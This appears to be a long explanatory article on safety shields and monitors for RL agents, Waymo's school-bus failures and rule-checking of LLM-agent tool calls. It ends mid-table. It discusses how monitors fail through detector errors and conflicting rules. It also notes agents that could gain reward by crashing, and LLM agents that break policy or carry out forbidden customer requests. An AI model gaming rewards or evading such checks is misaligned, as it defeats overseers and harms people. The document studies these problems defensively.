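| Collect Xs, avoid Os | Yes | 7,500 → 0 | 10.5 → 10.5 |
| Follow a car at a set distance | Yes | 13,983 → 0 | 529 → 967 |
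| Reach a goal among obstacles | Yes | 3,733 → 0 | 0.233 → 0.228 |
| Clean up messes among obstacles | No | 3,819 → 0 | −0.25 → −0.225 |

In the first three tasks, unsafe actions lose reward or end the attempt. The monitor barely reduced the reward in these tasks, and in the car-following task it nearly doubled it.

In the last task, hitting an obstacle removes it and scatters new messes, and the agent earns reward for cleaning them up, so it can gain reward by crashing on purpose. The monitor prevented every crash, but both agents ended with negative rewards and neither learned the task well. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much reward an agent gives up by avoiding violations that would increase it.

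A fixed monitor can also reduce performance more than these tasks suggest. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) compared a fixed shield with one that a program keeps improving and re-verifying as the agent learns. The agent performed better with the improving shield on 4 of 10 control tasks, by a wide margin on two of them. On most tasks, computing new shields took up the bulk of the training time. The system also receives state variables directly instead of images.

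VSRL's main contribution is to give the constraint its own explicit state while still letting the policy use the full image. In the first task, the detector finds the agent and the Os but not the Xs, because safety doesn't depend on the Xs. The policy still learned to collect the Xs from the pixels, which an agent with a concept bottleneck could not have done from the same list of objects. Engineers therefore need to name and detect only what the rule mentions, and commercial driving systems divide the work in the same way. As with other monitors that run beside a black-box policy, the policy's reasons remain unreadable.

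### What a bounded error leaves out

Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems. The first held in their tests partly because the images were simple and the detector had been trained on pictures of the same objects. For a camera on a road, nobody can prove that the detector's error will always stay within a fixed number of metres.

In the braking example, suppose the engineers set ε to 2 metres, but the detector reports a gap of 30 metres when the true gap is 25. At 14 m/s, the monitor lets the vehicle hold its speed. Half a second later the gap is 18 metres and the vehicle needs 19.6 metres to stop. Even if the detector is now correct and the vehicle brakes fully, it hits the obstacle at 4 m/s. If the detector misses the obstacle altogether, the monitor has no gap to put into the formula and permits everything.

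The third assumption also depends on the detector, because it requires the equations of motion to allow every change from one detected position to the next. If a parked car's detected position jumps by a metre between frames, the assumption fails even if each error is within ε. The gap may then appear to shrink so suddenly that no action passes the test.

Hunt and colleagues suggest improving the detector with tools from research on adversarial robustness, which deals with inputs designed to fool a network. These tools could reduce the detector's errors, but they wouldn't supply the missing bound.

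### Weighting actions by the probability that they are safe

Detectors usually output probabilities, which VSRL's monitor doesn't use. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues keep them. Their shield combines the detector's probabilities with logical rules to compute how likely each action is to be safe, and then adjusts the policy:

new probability of an action = old probability × P(safe if the agent takes it) ÷ P(safe under the old policy).

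In their driving example, the detector assigns probability 0.8 to an obstacle in front, 0.2 to one on the left and 0.5 to one on the right. Accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. To complete the example, assume that turning towards an obstacle always causes a crash and that braking or doing nothing never does.

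| Action | Old probability | Probability of being safe | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 50% | 28% | 27% |
| Turn right | 20% | 50% | 19% |
| Turn left | 10% | 80% | 15% |
| Brake | 10% | 100% | 19% |
| Do nothing | 10% | 100% | 19% |

The chance of a safe step rises from 52% to 68%. Yang and colleagues prove that this adjustment never makes a policy less safe, according to the model's own probabilities. But the car still accelerates about a quarter of the time, because the shield only makes dangerous actions less likely, and removes an action completely only if it has no chance of being safe. The result also depends on how accurate the probabilities are. If a detector wrongly reports "no obstacle" with 99% confidence, this shield's safety estimates will be wrong too.

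Because the adjustment is a smooth formula, the policy can learn through it. Training also penalizes policies that are likely to be unsafe. Yang and colleagues compared the resulting agent with an unshielded agent and with one using a yes-or-no shield, which rounds each sensor reading to 0 or 1. The table shows violations during training, scaled separately for each task.

| Task | No shield | Yes-or-no shield, perfect / noisy sensors | Probabilistic shield, perfect / noisy sensors |
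|---|---|---|---|
| Collect stars, avoid fires | 0.90 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Same, with random slips | 0.89 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.42 / 0.35 |
| Pac-Man, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
| Pac-Man, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.59 |
| Car racing, smooth track | 0.60 | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.21 / 0.18 |
| Car racing, winding track | 0.55 | 0.67 / 0.51 | 0.17 / 0.17 |

Yang and colleagues report that, with noisy sensors, their shield led to 24.5% fewer violations than the yes-or-no shield and 51.3% fewer than no shield. They attribute part of the benefit to not rounding the sensor readings. However, the advantage over the yes-or-no shield was just as large with perfect sensors, at 25.7%. The noisy sensors were still more than 99% accurate, so the experiment provides little evidence about poor detectors.

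The biggest differences are in car racing, because the sensors report whether there is grass ahead, to the left or to the right, but have no concept for speed. A car that is already sliding can leave the track after an action that the rules classify as safe. Even with perfect sensors, the yes-or-no shield led to more violations than no shield. Yang and colleagues label this shield "VSRL", but it uses these simpler rules and redraws actions from the policy until one passes. The result therefore doesn't contradict the theorems about VSRL, whose braking test includes speed.

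Looking further ahead makes the probabilistic shield safer but quickly makes it much slower. In Pac-Man, going from one step to three cut violations from 0.82 to 0.57 and raised the time per evaluation from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. A fourth step would have taken 27 seconds.

### Learning the abstraction as well

Engineers can't always list the relevant objects or write the equations of motion. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduces latent shielding, in which the agent learns both. The agent trains a *world model*, a network that compresses each observation into a vector, called a latent state, and predicts which vector will follow each action. Another part of the network labels each vector "safe" or "unsafe", having learned from examples that a program checked against a temporal-logic rule, such as "don't enter a red square".

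Before each action, the shield uses the world model to simulate several short futures. If too many contain an "unsafe" vector, the shield looks for another action. He et al. switch the shield on only after some training, because an untrained world model might label everything unsafe and stop the agent from exploring.

The table compares agents with and without a latent shield. In the cliff task, a car must stop close to an edge while its controls sometimes stick.

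| Task | Test reward | Violations per test episode | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 13,148 → 15,067 | 2.25 → 0.30 | 2,306 → 1,262 |
| New grid each time | 6,825 → 8,084 | 33.7 → 4.5 | 15,309 → 14,018 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 10.8 → 8.6 | 0 → 0 | 90 → 58 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 6.6 → 8.1 | 0.54 → 0.18 | 158 → 92 |

The shield usually improves both safety and reward, but it does not strictly enforce any constraint. As in Waga and colleagues' method, some violations have to happen during training, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the method loses the formal guarantees of earlier shields. On both grids, a shield that looked ahead in the simulator itself, like the one Giacobbe and colleagues used for Atari, allowed no violations.

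The rule is also no longer readable. The program that labels the training examples mentions "red square", but the finished shield checks the rule only through a network that classifies vectors as safe or unsafe. To change the rule, engineers would have to relabel the examples and retrain the network. An auditor can convert the simulated futures back into pictures to see what the model predicted, but the pictures don't show which feature made the network classify a vector as unsafe.

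A safety filter can be trained on images without anyone noticing that they lack a relevant feature. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot arm that held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to keep the wax from exceeding 72°C. A filter trained on ordinary colour images failed to lift the pan in time in 85% of trials, while one that also had an infrared camera succeeded in all 20. An engineer who had to write "temperature < 72" would have seen immediately that the robot needed a way to measure temperature.

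Accuracy figures can understate such a gap. A simple classifier was 87% accurate on colour images and 97% accurate on infrared at telling whether the wax was overheating. But Kim and colleagues estimate that the colour images removed only 22% of the uncertainty about overheating, compared with 80% for infrared. The colour classifier was accurate mostly because the wax usually wasn't overheating.

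A world model can also be wrong about what happens next. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a model that, in an unfamiliar situation, predicted that the robot would jump from danger to a safe place. Some filters use several trained models and treat disagreement between them as a warning, but this misses a mistake that all the models make.

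In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) instead measure the prediction error after each step by comparing the predicted vector with the one computed from the new observation. Their filter uses the recent errors to draw a ball around the next prediction and judges the action by the least safe vector in that ball. In a simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Earlier filters let it crash, while the new one detected the growing error and steered away in time.

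Cao and Bansal's guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius of the ball. With plausible settings, the limit might be 17% of 1,000 steps. The guarantee doesn't limit the number of crashes, and a single large error at the wrong moment can cause one. It also assumes that the new run resembles the runs used for calibration, which may well be false if the new run includes an unexpected slippery patch.

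### Guarantees when perception can fail

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) keeps the named states but does not assume that the detector's error is bounded. Its detector outputs a set of possible states instead of a single one. The method uses labelled images to make the sets just large enough to include the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

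In the example, a small simulated robot stands in for an aircraft that has to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The state combines one of five sideways positions with one of three headings. Raising the chosen probability made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway but also made the sets larger. Often no action was then safe in every state in the set, so the aircraft got stuck.

The 95% applies to images like those used for calibration, which came from random positions on the taxiway. A shielded controller visits some positions more often than others, and the detector may be less accurate there. Scarbro and colleagues therefore leave a safety guarantee for the complete system to future work.

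*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) presents a shield for agents whose detectors make mistakes. For each true state, Scarbro and Mangal estimate how often the detector gives each answer. These rates don't change when the controller visits a state more or less often. Like Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, they replace each estimate with a range, and the shield tracks every probability distribution over states that fits those ranges.

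In a small example, there are two states, and the agent is between 40% and 60% sure that it is in the first. The detector then gives an answer that is 70–90% likely in the first state and 20–40% likely in the second. At worst, the probability of the first state is now

0.4 × 0.7 ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%,

and at best it is 87%. If an action is safe only in the first state, a shield that requires 60% certainty blocks it.

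Let β be the required certainty, and let γ be the minimum probability that an action stays safe when the shield is right about the state. With high probability over the data used to estimate the ranges, the agent stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H. This bound shrinks quickly as H grows. With γ = 1 and H = 20, it is 82% for β = 0.99 and 36% for β = 0.95.

Scarbro and Mangal also compared the two methods on the taxiing task, with each set to minimise failures:

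| Shield | Left the safe range | Got stuck | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of possible states | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Ranges of probabilities | 32% | 46% | 22% |

Neither result would be acceptable for a real aircraft. The first shield avoids failures mainly by stopping almost every run. In another version of the task, the belief-support shield of Carr and colleagues, which treats barely possible states the same as likely ones, blocked nearly every run from the start. In a pole-balancing task where each observation nearly identified the state, 97–99% of runs finished safely with every shield that could be computed. Improving the detector may therefore help more than improving the shield.

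The probability-range method was too slow for the two larger tasks, which had only 82 and 344 states. Its guarantee also requires the detector's true error rates to stay within the estimated ranges, so it no longer applies if, for example, fog makes the detector worse than it was on the labelled images.

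## Waymo's robotaxis and the stopped school bus

Nobody can put a fixed limit on a detector's errors on public roads, where Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates several thousand driverless cars. Waymo's software keeps a record of the objects around each car, much as formal monitors over detected objects require, and a separate layer checks each planned path before the car follows it. Waymo cars have nevertheless passed stopped school buses many times since September 2025. The federal investigations that followed show in some detail how a rule that is easy to state can fail even in a system that represents the objects it refers to.

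### Named objects and unnamed vectors

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a company post from December 2025, describes a large model with three parts:

- The *sensor fusion encoder* combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It handles quick reactions.
- The *driving vision-language model*, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lanes may be clear, but this part can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.
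- The *world decoder* uses the output of the other two parts to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories, or planned paths, for the car.

The parts exchange *embeddings*, vectors of numbers whose meaning nobody assigns in advance. The model also outputs things an engineer can read, such as objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo trains the parts together, adjusting all of them in response to errors in the final trajectory.

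The decoder receives the embeddings as well as the objects, so this is not a strict concept bottleneck. If an engineer changed "stop arm out" from "no" to "yes" in the object record, the trajectory might stay the same, because the embeddings could still carry the original evidence. The robots that played tag had a similar problem, since a program could correct their named concepts but not their unnamed values.

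Waymo keeps the embeddings essentially because of the information gap. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov argues that nobody can list a sufficient set of variables for good driving. A hand-designed record might keep a vehicle's type, speed and turn signal but lose something else that matters. Understanding AI suspects that Waymo's model learns its own vector for each object, as in a 2024 Waymo research paper. Some of the numbers in a pedestrian's vector might encode the positions of the head, arms and legs.

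Waymo says the readable objects are also useful for safety checks while the car is driving, efficient simulation, and feedback for training and evaluation. The objects also let engineers test one part of the system at a time. For example, if engineers know what was in a scene, they can check whether the encoder found it all.

The checking layer is a kind of shield. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, it compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

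But the same post calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. A shield computed from a temporal-logic rule comes with a proof that covers every action, as long as its assumptions hold. A trained checker makes its own errors, and a person can't read it like a formula. Waymo may have written the limits by hand and used networks only to work out when they apply, but the post doesn't say.

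Waymo also calls the layer independent, but it may be only partly so. According to Waymo's December post, the decoder that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them, and the readable objects come from the same model. If the encoder misses a stop arm, the checking layer may miss it too.

### Tesla's argument for end-to-end driving

Tesla used to build its driving software from explicit parts. According to Understanding AI, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said at a conference that this had made the software much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla therefore replaced the old code with an end-to-end network. Elluswamy concedes that explicit states help with auditing, but objects that some of what a driver needs to know is too hard to specify.

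No statute specifies how long a car should wait behind a parked delivery van before crossing the centre line to pass it. A good driver weighs the view ahead, the traffic behind and the chance that the van is about to leave. A programmer would need a formula for that trade-off, while a network can learn it from recordings of good drivers.

The argument is weaker for school buses, because legislatures have already written the rule. Stopped buses are also rare in driving data. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, says in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that rare situations with unusual rules are where he would expect end-to-end learning to have trouble. A stop sign on a bus or in a crossing guard's hand means something different from one on a post. He doesn't claim that this caused Waymo's failures. His concern applies to both companies, since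 Waymo also trains its model end to end.

The two sides may be closer than their publicity suggests. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a network, and that the network can still have separate parts. Understanding AI notes that Waymo's model would look much like Tesla's without the sensor fusion encoder. Wayve, a start-up that promotes a single network for the whole driving task, includes a "safety expert" subsystem in its diagram but has not publicly explained what it does.

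Each company has an interest in the outcome. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai says that pure end-to-end systems can't meet Waymo's safety standard at the scale it operates. Axios observes that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would also benefit Waymo because of its long head start in testing. A lidar requirement would be costly for Tesla, which relies on cameras alone. Wayve raised $1 billion partly by presenting its approach as a radical break with companies like Waymo.

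### Guardrails at NVIDIA, GM and Mobileye

NVIDIA, which sells chips and driving software to many carmakers, runs two systems side by side in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end network does the main driving, and what NVIDIA calls a "parallel classical safety stack" has separate components for perception, prediction and planning. A diagram in NVIDIA's product brief shows the car's controls receiving either a plan from the network that has passed the guardrails or a fallback plan. This resembles a shield that lets the policy choose and replaces its choice only if that choice is unsafe.

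The trade site SelfDrivingCars360 describes NVIDIA's guardrails as deterministic and rule-based, unlike Waymo's AI-based layer. An auditor can read such rules and predict what they will do with a given input. Marco Pavone, who leads NVIDIA's research on autonomous vehicles, says in NVIDIA's launch announcement that a system developed end to end can't be verified part by part in the traditional way. The second, rule-based system makes some of that verification possible again, but it also needs computing power, which NVIDIA sells.

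GM has chosen a more integrated design. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), GM's director of onboard autonomy, argues that guardrails around an end-to-end network improve safety but leave the network hard to inspect and validate. Agarwal proposes a design in which shared encoders feed components that output readable maps and tracks of moving objects. The trajectory planner receives these outputs together with embeddings, and guardrails check the planned trajectory against physics, drivable space and safety margins. The readable outputs also help with training, for example by making it possible to penalise collisions. GM hopes to derive all its products from this one system, from driver assistance to driverless cars.

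If GM's shared encoder misses an object, the planner and the guardrails may both miss it. NVIDIA's conventional system has its own perception and could still detect the object, although a truck that blocks the cameras would hide it from both systems. None of these company pages reports how often the guardrails step in or how often they fail.

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, took a more formal approach in 2017 with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It translates five principles of careful driving into formulas:

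- Keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to avoid hitting it if it brakes hard.
- Don't cut in so closely that the other driver has no time to respond.
- Don't insist on the right of way when another road user fails to yield.
- Slow down where something could be hiding a person or a vehicle.
- Avoid a crash whenever this is possible without causing another one.

The formulas depend on positions, speeds and a few agreed limits. Suppose one car follows another, both at 14 m/s. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates for half a second before its driver or software reacts, and needs 29.75 metres to stop, as in the earlier braking example. If the front car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it travels at least 12.25 metres, so the gap has to be at least 17.5 metres. Someone has to choose those limits, and the required gap shrinks if they assume that the front car brakes less sharply. According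 to NVIDIA's safety report, the company contributes to IEEE 2846, a 2022 engineering standard on the assumptions that such models should use.

RSS can check trajectories from any planner, including an end-to-end network. But its formulas are mainly about avoiding collisions and have no predicate for a stop arm. A car that passes a stopped school bus slowly enough to stop for any child who steps out could satisfy the formulas and still break the law.

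Crash statistics don't show how much any of these designs helps. Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers, based on more than 100 million driverless miles. But this figure describes the whole service, and the cars' lidar, radar, detailed maps and remote helpers may each account for part of the benefit. Measuring the effect of explicit states would require comparing the same car with and without them.

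Miles driven by older software are also limited evidence about a new release. Koopman raised this possibility before the cause of the school bus incidents was clear, and Waymo's explanation of them supports it.

### Staying stopped or getting out of the way

Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars in December 2025. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

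The cause was a conflict with another rule. Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from impeding priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses, and these had not caused the problem before. A release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

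A simplified version of the two rules might be:

*always (if bus-ahead and bus-signalling, then next not level-with-bus)*

*always (if impeding-priority-vehicle, then next driving-on)*

A car waiting just short of the bus can't obey both. Adding the school bus as an exception to the second rule, as Esterle and colleagues do with exceptions in motorway rules, removes the conflict:

*always (if impeding-priority-vehicle and not (bus-ahead and bus-signalling), then next driving-on)*

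This matches Waymo's account of its update, which it says stopped the software from putting the need to get out of the way above the need to stay stopped. But the formulas are only an illustration, because Waymo doesn't say whether its engineers wrote the original features as rules, gave them numerical weights or trained them into a network.

A wrong predicate may also have contributed. A bus that is loading children isn't trying to drive away, so a car waiting for it usually isn't impeding it. In those cases, the new prediction method wrongly set "impeding" to true, which exposed a ranking that was already wrong. If a public bus was stuck behind the Waymo car, "impeding" could be true and the conflict real. Correcting the ranking works in both situations, while better predictions would have helped only in the first. The NHTSA recall report doesn't mention whether Waymo changed the prediction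 method again.

Engineers can find some conflicts like this before a car drives. The method that Alshiekh and colleagues use to compute shields would flag a situation in which the car cannot follow both rules, if both are in the specification. A program that checked only the school bus rule would miss the conflict.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it with the stop arm still out. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the behaviour behind them. On October 30, a safety committee decided to issue an update outside the normal schedule, and the whole fleet had it by November 17.

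According to the NHTSA recall report, the cars' systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working as they passed the buses. That reduces the danger, but the rule is still needed because a child in front of a bus may be out of the sensors' view. Michigan Public (2025) quotes a letter from the Austin school district about a Waymo car that drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was "still in the road".

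### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The incidents continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account of one on January 12, 2026, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot order a recall.

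Just before eight in the morning, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The road had no divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

The Waymo car's software sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No" after a fourth vehicle had passed the bus. The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. The weather was clear, and nobody crashed.

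The conflict described in the recall report had no apparent role in this incident. The software requested the right information from the worker but received a false answer. The question also combined two conditions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker gave that answer.

The worker's answer acted much like an intervention in a concept bottleneck. In the experiments on X-rays and birds, the corrections came from labels that the researchers treated as true. But a remote worker viewing a street through a car's cameras can be wrong, and in some cases may be less reliable than the detector.

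One safeguard would be to let the car continue only if the worker and the car's own detectors both indicate that the signals are off. This would make the car overcautious, as the shield that Scarbro and colleagues built did for a taxiing aircraft. The car would sometimes wait behind a parked bus unnecessarily, and remote help would be less useful for getting it moving again.

A predicate can also be wrong because the sensors can't detect the evidence. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. According to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, Waymo said that the bus had partly blocked a driveway and that the car could not see its flashing lights or stop sign. Other clues, such as the shape and colour of the bus, may still have been visible. A cautious rule could treat a stopped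 school bus as signalling until the car has a clear view of its lights and stop sign.

### Incidents after the fix

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its software update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses. The Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Education Week (2026) reports that by late January 2026 the district had documented 23 incidents in total, including some after the December recall.

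Koopman counts two failed fixes and estimates that Waymo's record with school buses was much worse than that of human drivers, perhaps by a factor of ten. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. A firm comparison would need to include how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered, and how many each passed. People break this rule too. In the Austin incident, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus did not belong to Waymo's fleet.

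On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 cars, nearly three quarters of Waymo's fleet. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The total number of incidents is confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't tell how many happened after the update.

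Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. Waymo's reply and NHTSA's statement could both be true, because all the later incidents could have happened between November 2025 and March 2026. A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

The absence of citations is weaker evidence than an absence of violations would be, because someone has to record a violation before the police can issue a citation. Austin's school buses have cameras that film passing vehicles, but in Atlanta the reports depended on people happening to see a robotaxi pass a bus. Schools also closed for the summer during this period. If Austin's cameras kept running through the autumn, a lack of citations there would be a good sign.

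On November 17, California's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". This later order does not concern school buses. Waymo linked it to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, as KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports.

### What a checking layer could have caught

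A simple checker could block every trajectory that passes a signalling school bus. If it had taken its value for "bus-signalling" from the car's own software, it would have helped with only one of the failures.

| Case | Software's value for "bus-signalling" | True value | Checker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, September 2025 | No, because the signals were out of view, according to Waymo | Yes | Allows the pass |
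| Recalled software, autumn 2025 | Probably yes, since the car was yielding to the bus | Yes | Blocks the pass |
| Austin, January 12, 2026 | No, after the remote worker's answer | Yes | Allows the pass |

Ranking a rule above all others can resolve its conflicts with them, but it can't correct a false value that the rule relies on. In Atlanta and in the January incident, the checker would have logged that the car obeyed the rule. The evidence that the car broke it came from a witness's video and the bus's cameras.

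Waymo has not made public whether its checking layer covers the school bus rule. Waymo's August 2026 post says the layer checks traffic laws but doesn't mention school buses, and the recall report doesn't mention the layer. If the layer was active in the recalled cars, it did not stop them from passing the buses. It may have lacked the rule or ranked the two rules the same way as the rest of the software. A trained checker could also have misjudged the trajectory. The NTSB may clarify this, though Koopman expects its final report to take one to two years.

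Explicit states did help diagnose the failures. Waymo could explain the autumn failures in terms of a predicted intention and a car that was supposedly in the way, and its engineers could then change the ranking that had caused them. In January, the NTSB could quote the question and answer that preceded the violation. With a network that turns pixels directly into steering commands, engineers could still have traced the problem to the August release by comparing versions, but they would have had more trouble working out why the car moved.

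But the explanation comes from Waymo, and nobody outside the company has published a test of it. The explanation also covers only one cause. The update corrected the conflict Waymo had identified, but the January incident happened in a different way.

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating in the mornings and afternoons when students use the buses. Enforcing this restriction requires only a clock and a map, not the ability to recognise a bus, but Waymo would have had to suspend service in the area for several hours each school day. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether the company had stopped operating at those times or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request, according to Koopman. He suggests that it could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus locations from online tracking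 apps to keep the cars away from the buses.

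## Language-model agents whose tool calls are checked against rules

Waymo's cars passed school buses partly because their software had the wrong value for "bus-signalling". Errors of this kind are much less common in software agents. A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling *tools*, functions that look up an order, send an email or change a booking. To call a tool, the model writes a line such as refund(order = 17, amount = 50). Ordinary software then runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. Every action therefore has a name, labelled arguments, a result and a place in a sequence. The agent produces this explicit state whether or not anyone monitors it. For example, a program can tell whether the agent has requested a refund by comparing two strings.

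Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, found that better grounding would help their monitor only slightly. They replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which customer-service agents had done something forbidden, and the monitor caught 75.1% of them. Given perfect values for its most influential predicate, it caught 75.4%. They attribute the remaining misses to gaps in the rules.

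Many written policies suit this kind of check. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined policies for customer-service agents, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant, and found that ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%). For 88 of those, a simple check was enough, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. Three policies are a small sample, and a language model wrote the medical one. But the checks are often missing even where they would be easy to add. In one widely used airline test, the rule against cancelling a flight that has already flown appears only in the agent's instructions, and agents sometimes break it.

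### Checking a refund while the model writes it

Agent-C, a system that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, enforces rules about the order of tool calls. A simplified version of one of its rules for an online shop is:

*before(refund(order = o), true, f: find_user(email = e), output(f) = owner(o))*

Before the agent refunds order o, it must have called find_user, and that call must have returned the order's owner. The "true" means the rule covers every refund, and a condition in its place would narrow the rule. The function owner(o) reads the shop's database, so a rule can depend on facts that don't appear in the earlier calls. The tools' developers have to supply such functions.

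Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, which adds "for every" and "there is" to the usual "and", "or" and "not":

*for every step t: if call t is refund(o), then there is a step s < t such that call s is find_user and output(s) = owner(o)*

Suppose a second rule requires every refund to go to the original payment method or to a gift card. Mia paid for order 17 by credit card, and order 22 belongs to someone else. A short session might run like this:

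| Step | Call the model proposes | Agent-C's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | refund(order 17, card) | Rejects it, because nobody has identified the customer |
| 2 | find_user(Mia's email) | Allows it, and the tool returns "Mia" |
| 3 | refund(order 22, card) | Rejects it, because Mia doesn't own order 22 |
| 4 | refund(order 17, PayPal) | Rejects it, because Mia paid by card |
| 5 | refund(order 17, card) | Allows it |

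Agent-C adds each proposed call to the list of calls so far. A standard solver, Z3, then searches for a continuation of the session that satisfies every rule. At step 1 it finds none, because no later call can put an identity check before the refund.

The language also has "after" rules, such as "after opening a file, close it". Opening the file doesn't break this rule, because the agent can still close it later. When the agent tries to finish, the solver checks again, but if the file is still open, Agent-C can only end the session with an error. It can't make the agent close the file, so it mostly detects violations of this kind of rule rather than preventing them.

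Agent-C's check is also more lenient than the shield for the water tank, which allowed an action only if the system could stay safe whatever the environment did. Agent-C allows an action if at least one possible continuation satisfies the rules. It would therefore let the agent open a file even if closing that file required an approval that might be refused.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C passes on is consistent with the rules. The proof assumes that no other process changes the database in the meantime, and the result depends on how accurately the functions read the database.

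Agent-C can intervene before the model has finished its reply. A language model writes in *tokens*, pieces of words that it picks according to probabilities. If the model's weights are public, Agent-C lets it write the tool's name, then checks that each argument it writes has the right type. If the solver rejects the completed call, Agent-C deletes the tokens back to the tool's name and lets the model try again. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal all the probabilities, so with those models Agent-C discards the whole reply and prompts the model again. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, completed 42.1% of shop tasks when Agent-C deleted tokens and retried, compared with 36.5% when it discarded the reply and prompted again. Deleting and retrying also used 40% fewer output tokens.

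### What perfect conformance measures

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. They added 17 adversarial tasks in each setting, where the customer wants something forbidden, such as a change to someone else's order. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, which uses simpler rules, and with DynaGuard, a language model that checks each call against the written policy. The table gives results for the shop.

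| Agent's model | Guardrail | Followed the policy | Completed the task within the policy | Did the harm requested in adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
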